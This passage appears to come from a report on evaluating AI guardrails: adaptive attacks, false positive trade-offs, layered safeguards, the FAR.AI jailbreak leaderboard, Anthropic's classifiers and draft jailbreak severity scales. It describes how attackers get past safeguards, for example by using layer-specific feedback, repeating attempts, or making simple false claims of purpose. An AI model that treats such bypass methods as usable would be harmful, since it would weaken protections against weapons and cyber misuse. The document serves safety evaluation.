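Two guardrails can both fail every test and still differ greatly in how hard they are to beat. Davies reports that his team eventually broke every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. An evaluator who recorded only the success rate, which stayed at 100%, would have missed this improvement.

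The tester should include failed attempts, computing charges and working time when reporting how much effort an attack took. The tester should also record what access the attacker had, because a search that took an hour with the classifier's exact scores might take weeks for someone who sees only whether a message went through.

### False positives at the same threshold

The tester also has to run harmless messages through the same version of the guardrail at the same threshold. Since harmless messages greatly outnumber attacks, even a small rise in false positives matters.

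*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that attack success rates can be misleading on their own. The researchers' attacks initially compromised one type of web-browsing agent in 91.5% of cases. After they retrained a detector on those attacks, none succeeded, but the detector's false alarm rate on that agent rose from 1.1% to 38.9%. On another agent, it reached 76.7%. The harmless pages were made to resemble the attack pages, so ordinary browsing would probably trigger fewer false alarms. Even so, the retrained detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general.

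Comparisons between guardrails have the same problem. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system caught 93.9% of published jailbreaks aimed at one model, compared with 72.0% for Meta's Llama Guard 4. The competing guardrails ran at default settings, not at matched false positive rates, so part of the lead may come from blocking more readily. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) compares detectors more fairly, holding each to a false positive rate of 5% and then 1%, but it leaves out adaptive attackers.

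### Why fixed test sets mislead

Many published detection rates come from fixed collections of known attacks. These collections are easy to run and let people compare products, but developers may have trained their guardrails on the same texts or similar ones.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that Young wrote for the study. Detection ranged from 54% to 91% on the public prompts and from 3% to 50% on the new ones. The model with the best overall score, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. One of IBM's models had a gap of 6.5 percentage points between the two sets.

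Young suspects that the guardrail scored higher on the public prompts because its training data included them. That is plausible, but many of his new prompts also presented harmful requests as business or research work, which may make them harder to judge even for a guardrail that has seen neither set. The new set is small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and the sources he lists add up to 100 more prompts than his stated total. Neither problem could account for a drop of 57 points, but they make the exact size of the gap uncertain.

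Young showed each prompt once and didn't revise the ones that failed, so his results don't measure how well a guardrail resists an attacker who keeps trying. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences, including three detectors, and then designed an attack against each one. Every defence failed more than half the time against these attacks. A detector from Protect AI had flagged 61% of the original attacks, but it flagged 1% of the adapted attacks on one agent and 10% on the other.

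On one agent, the original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time with no defence, so almost any defence would have looked good against them. The study was limited to two small models and 100 test cases, gave the attacker full access to the model and the defence, and didn't measure false positives. It establishes that the original tests badly overstated the protection, but not how often an attacker without that access would succeed.

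*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale with twelve published defences, four of them guardrails. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

| Detector | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Protect AI's detector | over 90% |
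| Meta's PromptGuard | over 90% |
| Google's Model Armor | over 90% |
| PIGuard | 71% |

These rates aren't comparable with success rates per attempt, because they were measured at the end of a search in which the attacker could see each detector's score and revise the attack. By the earlier arithmetic, a detector that has a 98% chance of stopping each independent attempt would still let at least one through 98% of the time if an attacker made 200. A vendor's good figure and a researcher's bad one can therefore both be correct.

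Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time. A guardrail that survives an automated attacker may therefore still fail against people. Nasr and colleagues still thought detectors were useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, as one part of a larger defence.

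Some defences lose less of their effectiveness when the attacker adapts. The one in *Composable Trust for Language Models* stopped 94% of injections in a fixed set and 87% after the attacker adapted. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) gave attackers three rounds to refine their attacks against a guard for AI agents. The guard cut attack success from 43.3% to 8.3% in one category, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% in the hardest. Three rounds is a small budget, so these are best treated as early results, not as proof that the guard can withstand adaptive attacks.

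### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues measured breadth and cost together on the flagship models of four companies. They randomly combined 67 publicly known or adapted techniques into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester built 500 more by hand. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

The researchers tested in three stages because running every attack on every request would have cost too much. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept the attacks that worked on at least half. They repeated this with 24 new requests, then ran the remaining attacks on the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded at least 75% of the time on the full set.

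| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,200 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,200 if one exists |

The researchers found no universal jailbreak at any price. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), mentions "no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000", which might suggest that they found one above that price. They calculated the $14,200 using the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks were universal, and they worked out what a search at that rate would cost. The rule fits this test unusually well because the researchers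 drew the attacks at random from a defined pool.

The dollar amounts cover charges for using the models and assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They also depend on how efficiently the attacker searches. If the attacker skipped the quick first test and ran every candidate in full, the typical cost in a single domain would rise from $164 to $925 on Grok 4.5 and from $393 to about $3,300 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

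A single price per model also doesn't show differences between subjects. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including the two that failed on other subjects. It would be a mistake to treat a report about a biological request as routine just because the same model costs $58 to break in general.

The leaderboard has two larger limits for judging one guardrail. It tests each company's whole product, so a failure doesn't show whether a classifier or the model's own training was at fault. It also excludes attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which Timm and colleagues say can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Because the attacks are cheap and built largely from public techniques, failing indicates a serious problem, but passing is a low bar, as FAR.AI acknowledges in the minimum standard it published alongside the results.

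### Whether real attackers are this capable

Guardrail owners sometimes object that these tests use attackers far stronger than any they will meet. This is partly true. Few outsiders have the full access that Zhan and colleagues assumed, and the operator of a hosted guardrail can keep its scores hidden. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, rather than how much effort that would take.

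The reply is weaker for guardrails that anyone can download, such as Protect AI's detector, because an attacker can study a copy for as long as they like. It also doesn't explain the results of the human competition, whose participants succeeded with limited information about the defences.

The best evidence about actual attackers comes from their own records. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* (August 2026) examines prompt logs from criminals and other hackers who used AI coding tools. The hackers had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Cisco Talos found none of the sophisticated methods common in academic papers. Most of the hackers got what they wanted anyway, often with a simple, unverified claim about themselves or their purpose.

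The owners are therefore right that many real attackers are less skilled than researchers, but in these logs the safeguards often failed against the less skilled ones too. Sometimes the model refused too late, as when it wrote one person the basic version of a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic before it began to refuse. Another person was refused and switched to a model without safeguards, which completed the task.

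The study can't provide a success rate for a guardrail. It covers only people who carelessly exposed their logs, so it may miss the most capable attackers. Much of the activity involved security work that has legitimate uses, where harm is harder for a guardrail to detect than in a request for a nerve agent. Cisco Talos also counts a model's own refusals as "guardrails", so some of the failures may have involved no separate classifier.

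A tester can account for both unskilled and expert attackers by running a simple test before the adaptive one. If unskilled attempts get through, the owner has a problem regardless of what experts could do. If only a well-funded adaptive attacker succeeds, the verdict depends on whether the guardrail protects something such an attacker would want. A filter that keeps a shop's chatbot polite doesn't have to withstand a month of expert work, but one that guards information about biological weapons might.

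### Reading a defence paper's own adaptive test

Researchers who propose a defence increasingly include an adaptive attack in the same paper. This is better than relying on a fixed test set, but they are testing their own defence, and a weak attack makes it look strong. The Data Sentinel paper reported almost no misses against adaptive attacks that its own researchers chose. Nasr and colleagues later included Data Sentinel among the twelve defences they studied, and their attack got past it in every case.

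*MINE* (2026), a good example to practise on, proposes a filter that removes hostile passages from a document before an AI model reads it. The researchers tested it against an attacker who knew the algorithm and all its settings and designed an attack to get past the filter. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of documents and 23.20% on another. They conclude that *MINE* is the only usable defence under this attack.

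The test is sound in several respects. The attacker had full knowledge, so the result doesn't depend on keeping the method secret. The researchers also report that the model still answered the user's question correctly 85.45% of the time on the first set and 65.13% on the second, more often than with any competing defence. They aimed the attack at their own filter, so the competitors had no obvious disadvantage.

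The test's main weakness is that it used a single attack design. A real attacker who failed would try a different one, perhaps aimed at another part of the defence. Readers can judge how hard the researchers tried by the number of designs, the number of revisions after failure and the budget for each. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out the attacker's knowledge, the methods, the measurements and the meaning of each possible result before reporting the test, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

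It also matters whether the attack works at all. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence against prompt injection, used an automated attacker that learns from its successes. In most tests the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper leaves these runs out of its results rather than reporting them as near-perfect protection, and states that a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A useful check is to run the same attack on an unprotected model, because an attack that fails there can't show anything about the defence.

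The success rates for *MINE* also compound over repeated attempts. At 23.20% per attempt, an attacker who could plant ten independent documents would have about a 93% chance of at least one success. At 4.76%, it would take about 50 documents to reach 91%. The attempts may not be independent, since some documents could be much easier to exploit than others, but neither rate is low enough to justify using the filter as a security boundary. Both rates are also lower bounds on what an attacker can achieve, because a better attack could only raise them.

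## How to test several layers together

Owners often respond to a reported evasion by saying that other layers would have caught the attack. They may well be right, because a product can have an input classifier, a model trained to refuse, an output classifier and staff who ban abusive accounts, and an attacker who gets past one of these may still achieve nothing. But owners need evidence about the other layers to support this claim, and such evidence is scarce. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

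The handler can settle some cases by checking what the reporter attacked. If the reporter got a harmful result from the live product, every layer that acts during the exchange failed to stop it. If the reporter tested the classifier by itself, the owner still has to find out what the rest of the product would have done.

### How much three layers let through

Suppose an input classifier, the model's own refusals and an output classifier each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

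Errors often overlap, because an attack that gets past one layer may get past the next for the same reason. Suppose the input classifier misses 10% of attacks, the model complies with 60% of those, and the output classifier misses 80% of the attacks that passed both. Then 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 4.8%, of attacks get through, which is 48 times the 0.1% expected if the errors were independent. The table shows what happens to 10,000 attacks.

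| Overlap between errors | Past the input classifier | Also past the model | Also past the output classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Partial | 1,000 | 600 | 480 |
| Complete | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Every row is consistent with the same results from testing each layer separately. The model can comply with 60% of the attacks that the input classifier missed but only 10% of all attacks, if it is better at refusing the ones that the classifier stops. An owner who found a 10% miss rate for each layer in separate tests can't tell whether the product would let through 10 of these attacks or 1,000.

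For two layers that check the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share that gets past both:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If ρ is 0, the formula reduces to simple multiplication. With two 10% miss rates it gives 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so the 6% that passed the first two layers in the partial row corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. The model was still worth having, because it stopped four in ten of the attacks that reached it. But an owner who assumed independence would have expected it to stop nine in ten.

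### When a second classifier isn't a backup

Multiplying miss rates also assumes that any layer can block an attack by itself. In a chain like Anthropic's, the second classifier never receives an attack that the first one misses.

Suppose the first classifier flags 99% of attacks and the second flags 90%, with independent errors. If either could block an attack alone, only 0.1% would get through. In a chain, both have to flag an attack to block it, so the system catches 0.99 × 0.9, or 89.1%, and misses 10.9%. An over-sensitive first classifier, like the one Cunningham and colleagues used, reduces the number of missed attacks. But any attack that evades the first classifier still gets through, so the owner can't dismiss a report of such an evasion by pointing to the second.

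### Attackers who can tell which layer blocked them

If three independent layers each let through 10% of attempts, 0.1% of attempts get past all three. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked therefore needs 1,000 tries on average. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked the attempt, and can work on each layer separately, needs about 10 tries per layer, or 30 in total. A fourth layer that also lets through 10% would raise the first attacker's average to 10,000 tries but the second's only to 40.

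The figure of 30 assumes that whatever gets past one layer keeps working while the attacker deals with the next. But a change that gets the attack past the output classifier may undo the part that got it past the input classifier, so the real number is probably between 30 and 1,000. *STACK* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack designed for layered systems succeeded on 71% of clearly harmful requests, and warns that tests with existing attacks could overestimate how robust such systems are.

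An owner can make this kind of search harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer acted. The drawback is that honest users don't learn why the product refused them. A notice like the one on Fable 5 helps those users, but an attacker also learns from it that a guardrail acted rather than the model.

Overlapping errors help attackers even without feedback. At a 4.8% success rate per attempt, an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts needs about 21 tries on average, fewer than the 30 needed to defeat three independent layers one at a time.

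### Name the harm and list the safeguards

Before claiming that another layer would have caught an attack, the owner has to specify the harm that layer would have prevented. The harm might be a user completing a weapon with a chatbot's help, which could take months, or an email assistant sending a file outside the company, which takes seconds. A ban two days later might prevent the weapon but not the leak.

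*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says developers should first state what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. They should then list the safeguards, gather evidence that these are sufficient, plan regular reassessments and decide whether everything together justifies that claim. The institute also recommends having outsiders gather or check the evidence.

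It sorts safeguards into three groups. System safeguards, such as classifiers and refusal training, stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour from the system. Access safeguards keep attackers from using the system at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time, for example by finding and fixing new jailbreaks. A list like this lets evaluators specify which "other layers" they are testing.

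The principles set no pass mark, and there is no universally accepted one. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, states that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective.

### Test the whole product

In an end-to-end test, testers attack the product as users receive it, with every layer running in its usual order. They count an attack as successful only if the harm named at the start occurs. This accounts for overlapping errors without a separate calculation, and it can also reveal layers that are connected wrongly.

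Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the results of testing safeguards together with predictions from testing them separately. They put seven safeguards around a small open model from 2023 and attacked it with 100 harmful requests, running everything three times. One safeguard, a guard model that classifies prompts and answers, blocked nearly everything, so they also tested the six weaker ones without it. Their prediction for those six was the share of requests on which every one of them had failed when tested alone.

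| What they tested | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Model with no added safeguards | 74% |
| Best of the six weaker safeguards, alone | 65% |
| All six, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| All six, tested together | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven, tested together | 2% |

The six safeguards together did better than the best one alone, but by less than half the predicted improvement. Chance may explain part of the gap, because one unlucky run against any of the six removed a request from the prediction. The prediction was also too optimistic for a second model that refuses far more readily. The predicted figure was 1.3%, and the actual figure was 6.3%.

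Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given about 14%, which is much less accurate. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each safeguard together with the model, so every rate already includes the model's own refusals, and multiplying the rates counts those refusals six times. Before combining figures for separate layers, an owner should check that each figure describes the layer alone.

Combining layers can also cause more false alarms than expected. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. The model alone refused 8. When each of the seven safeguards was tested separately, 60 prompts were refused with at least one of them. With all seven together, 83 were refused, including 23 that hadn't been refused with any single safeguard. These prompts are much harder to judge than ordinary traffic, and the models are old and small, so the percentages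 wouldn't apply to a current product. The results still show why an owner should also measure false positives on the assembled system.

FAR.AI's leaderboard is another end-to-end test. Timm and colleagues used it to define the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A product meets the standard if no known or easily discovered attack of the listed kinds can reliably get useful help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that other developers already use, so a product that fails it lacks protection that was available. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness the testers found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence.

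If a product fails the standard with all its layers running, its owner can't argue that another layer would have helped. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks.

Timm and colleagues recommend screening a model's inputs, reasoning and outputs, and compare this to designing a plane that can land safely after one engine fails. The comparison works only if the layers fail for different reasons. Two engines that share a contaminated fuel supply can stop together, and attackers have a strong incentive to look for a similar shared weakness in a set of guardrails.

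### Test each layer with the others off

An end-to-end result can hide how much a product depends on one layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards together let through 2% of attacks, but the guard model was responsible for almost all of the blocking. Four of the other six let nearly every attack through unchanged. The owner of such a system would find this out only by testing the layers one at a time.

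Testers also need to try several kinds of attack on each layer. One filter in the experiment blocked every attack of one type and none of another at the same threshold. The guard model let through 3% of attacks from the main method but 19% from another that used about a thirtieth of the search effort. A single miss rate for a layer is misleading unless the owner also says which attacks produced it.

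The owner can then measure the overlap by switching off blocking, sending the same attacks to every layer and recording each verdict. A version of the model without refusal training can provide responses for the output classifier to check, because it will answer requests that the normal model would decline. The overlap is the share of attacks missed by one layer that the next layer also misses.

This takes a large test. If 1,000 attacks produced the proportions in the partial row above, 100 would pass the input classifier and 60 of those would also pass the model. The output classifier's 80% miss rate would be based on only 60 cases, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The more attacks the early layers stop, the more the owner needs to run to measure the later layers precisely.

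The owner should also record what happens with no safeguards. Two of Alotaibi and Ahmed's filters had a correlation of 1.0 on shared inputs because neither had blocked anything, so both passed on the model's own answers. Without this baseline, the correlation could be mistaken for proof that the filters share a weakness.

Safeguards' errors overlap partly because some requests are easier to get answered, whatever the safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice against the unprotected model, and the results of the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Adjusting for how easily each request was answered removed 71% of the association among the six weaker safeguards (34% on the second model). Choosing layers that work in different ways is sensible, but their errors won't be independent if they all protect a model that readily answers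 the same requests.

### Count bans, detection and response time

Bans limit how many attempts an attacker can make, though they don't stop any particular attempt. Suppose a company bans an account after 10 blocked attempts. An attacker who needs 1,000 tries would use up about 100 accounts, while one who needs 21 would use up two. If each new account takes a day to set up, the ban delays the first attacker by more than three months and the second by only a day or two. Bans therefore add the least when the other layers are weak and an attacker needs few tries, which makes them a poor substitute for those layers.

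Bans are also hard to test. If a company keeps banning its own testers, they spend less time looking for evasions and the results become erratic. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring bans separately. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's safety case is for a hypothetical company that wants to keep novices with less than $30,000 from causing large-scale harm.

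In the main test, the company leaves testers' accounts open. When it would have banned a tester, it tells them and adds a time penalty to their results. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that estimate for illegal methods that testers can't use. This produces a curve for each tester that plots how many harmful requests they got answered against the time they spent evading safeguards.

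The company then estimates how far this delay reduces the risk. If a user without safeguards in the way can make Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. The safeguards add E(r) days of evasion. Clymer and colleagues assume that the user then has the same chance of causing harm as before, but reaches it later:

chance with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days.

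For example, someone who needs 300 answers and can use 10 a day would take 30 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 90 days, they would finish on day 120. The safeguards prevent harm to the extent that people give up before then, and experts have to estimate how many would.

Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, though developers can choose cautious values to compensate. They call the calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. For someone handling a report, it is mainly useful because it measures classifiers, bans and fixes in the same unit, the attacker's time, so an owner can say how much each should contribute.

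A company can use the same approach to judge its response time. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak became public and all the safeguards stopped working. With the example values, the risk took three months to pass the company's limit, so a company that could respond within one month would have acted in time. Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily and acknowledge that it would be too slow if the harm took only days.

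Bans and fast responses help much less against prompt injection. The account that triggers the alarm belongs to the victim, so banning it punishes the wrong person. The file may also leave the company within seconds, in which case a quick response can protect only later victims. Incident response would then limit the damage from a successful attack, so an owner who lists it among the "other layers" hasn't shown that the company would have caught this one.

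### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the few layered systems with published figures for both their protection and their drawbacks. The name comes from the "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content that Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one classifier before the model and another after it. They invited 405 people to attack an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No one got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

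The version that people tested for 3,000 hours refused far more requests than later ones. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, which added 0.38 percentage points to the share of real traffic refused and 23.7% to the computing cost. In automated tests on new jailbreak attempts, the protected model refused more than 95%, compared with 14% for the model alone, which is good evidence of what the classifiers added. However, people often need to know whether a single system is both robust and practical, and the 3,000 hours of human testing and the 0.38% describe different versions.

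In the January 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems in one programme of human testing. In the table, an evasion is serious if it succeeded on at least six of the eight test questions. The computing figures cover only the safeguards, with the older design set at 100.

| System | Serious evasions | Test queries | Evasions per million queries | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
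|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two such classifiers in a chain | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly needs much less compute. Its first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as the model writes and takes almost no compute to run. The refusal rate improved less than a comparison with the 2025 figure of 0.38% suggests, because Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design already had a rate of only 0.073%.

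The improvement in protection is less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious evasion, which took 30 hours. If the final system were no better than the older design, the 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 serious evasions on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. This calculation assumes the queries were independent, which they weren't. The final system is probably stronger, but one evasion is too few to estimate by how much.

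The results also depend on who did the testing. Nobody in the reward programme found an attack on the chained classifiers that got all eight questions answered at the required level, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system using automated tools and considerable effort.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured whether their layers made the same mistakes, using about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier human testing. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, and it cost less. An owner needs this kind of evidence before relying on another layer, but nobody had designed the recorded attacks to defeat the combination.

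A report from the 2025 programme also supports testing the whole product. It seemed to show a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a paragraph, after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The classifier had worked, so a test of the classifier alone would have missed the error.

End-to-end tests can also show that an evasion is less useful than it looks. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of the kind that had defeated the older design, the model answered only 32.3% and 49% correctly. An attacker who gets past every layer may therefore receive bad instructions. This protection is unreliable, though, because the two attacks reduced accuracy by such different amounts that someone could probably find an attack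 that reduces it less.

### When the reply is justified

The owner needs to test an attack against the other layers before they can reasonably claim that those layers would have caught it. The simplest test is to turn off the evaded guardrail and run the rest of the product normally. If the remaining layers stop all 200 of 200 new attacks written by the same method, the rule of three puts their miss rate for this method below about 1.5%. The owner then needs an adaptive attacker to find out whether the result holds when someone tries to evade the remaining layers too.

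Without such a test, the reply may be right, but the owner is guessing. The guess is especially doubtful if it comes from multiplying separate miss rates, or if the other layer checks only what the evaded guardrail passes to it. A supplier that sells a classifier on its own doesn't know which other layers its customers have, so it can't use them to excuse a miss.

If the owner is right that other layers would stop the attack, the evasion is less serious, but the guardrail has still failed and the product depends on fewer layers than planned. How much this matters depends on which layer failed. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's system, a way past one of the filters that blocked nothing would make no difference. A reliable way past the guard model would leave only the six weaker safeguards, and attack success would rise from 2% to roughly 57%. The owner could have answered a report of either evasion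 by pointing to the other layers.

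## How to rate the severity of an evasion

Once a guardrail's owner accepts that it has failed, they must decide how urgently to respond, and may have to justify that decision to customers or a government. AI developers had no agreed scale for this before 2026, and they still have only drafts. Anthropic published its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) in July 2026, shortly after the US government restricted two of the company's models over a reported jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November.

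Both scales rate jailbreaks that help people carry out cyberattacks. Their ratings depend heavily on capability gain, which is what an evasion lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools allow.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from it, while ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how soon it could lead to real attacks. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies helping to draft the scale.

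| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
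| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The wording for ease of weaponisation comes from Anthropic's 30 June outline, which Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reproduces.

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, specifically whether the output would help an expert or only a beginner, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using AI models. A technique that takes a prompting specialist all afternoon might still give an expert hacker something they couldn't get elsewhere.

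Capability gain also depends on how reliable the output is. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 100 possible flaws in a program, but only five are real. If an expert needs four hours to check each one, checking them all takes 400 hours, or 80 hours per real flaw. If 95 were real, it would take just over four hours per real flaw. Anthropic gives a lower score in the first case because the attacker still has to supply the expert judgement that the model was meant to replace.

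The reviewer scores capability gain from 0 to 4. A score of 0 ends the rating, and the jailbreak is CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise, the reviewer adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level of CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical).

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If "several" meant four, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1 jailbreak, so averaging the levels of a company's open findings would be a mistake. Adding scores suits this kind of scale because each extra point can represent a multiplication of the risk. But addition alone would also give a high total to a famous prompt that works on everything and gives attackers nothing new, which the rule about zero capability gain prevents.

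A reviewer can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They can raise it if the jailbreak has already produced something dangerous in itself, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. They can also raise it if the developer has no quick way to stop the jailbreak, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with other unresolved findings.

### The Log4Shell example

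Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets an AI model to find this flaw, and rates its severity at different dates.

In two of the three versions, the jailbreak happens in December 2021, when no other tool can find the Log4Shell flaw. The attacker gains a great deal of capability, so the jailbreak gets a more serious rating. In the third version, it happens today, when every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in all three versions, but the rating is lower in the third because attackers' other tools have improved.

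Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two more of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection like those in common tutorials is rated CJS-0. If the rating didn't include a comparison to existing tools, an owner might have to treat the tutorial as an emergency because the guardrail should have blocked it.

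The comparison is easier than usual for Log4Shell, because the flaw is famous and anyone can check that today's scanners find it. When a jailbroken model finds a new flaw, nobody knows at first whether other models could have found it too, so someone has to test them before scoring capability gain.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Forum's framework also scores four components from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood.

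| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | About as capable of cyberattacks as a model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer the model | A beginner can start an automated attack with little effort |
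| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, special access or specialised computing | Anyone can look it up |

The severity and likelihood scores add up to a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for that rating, so a jailbreak that gives attackers very little can't get a high rating just because it is easy to use.

The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the Forum also plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks.

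A jailbreak that scores 0 can still be harmful. The Forum wants companies to handle such cases through their usual policies and standard cybersecurity ratings. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model overwhelm a website with traffic. Attackers can already buy this service, so the jailbreak provides no capability gain unless the model does it better.

This attack is a form of denial of service, which is also on Anthropic's list of uses that Fable 5's classifiers should always block. A jailbreak can therefore defeat a guardrail on the requests it is meant to stop and still rate as CJS-0. If the jailbreak works on 80% of attempts, the classifier is failing badly, whatever the severity level. The severity rating measures harm, so the owner also needs the success rate to judge the guardrail.

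The Forum's top score for capability gain is ambiguous, at least as Tom's Hardware describes it. Suppose someone removes every safeguard from an old model that is weaker than today's free tools. The model is now as capable as one without safeguards, which fits a score of 3, but it gives attackers nothing new, which fits a score of 0. The Forum presumably intends 0 and could use the comment period to say so.

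### One evasion rated on both scales

Suppose a researcher discovers a prompt that gets past the cyber guardrail on a company's newest model. The model then finds serious software flaws that no other available tool can find, and will also write malware. Anyone who pastes in the prompt gets these results on the first try, and the model does almost all the work. The researcher needed three months and a lot of compute to find the prompt, and has told only the company.

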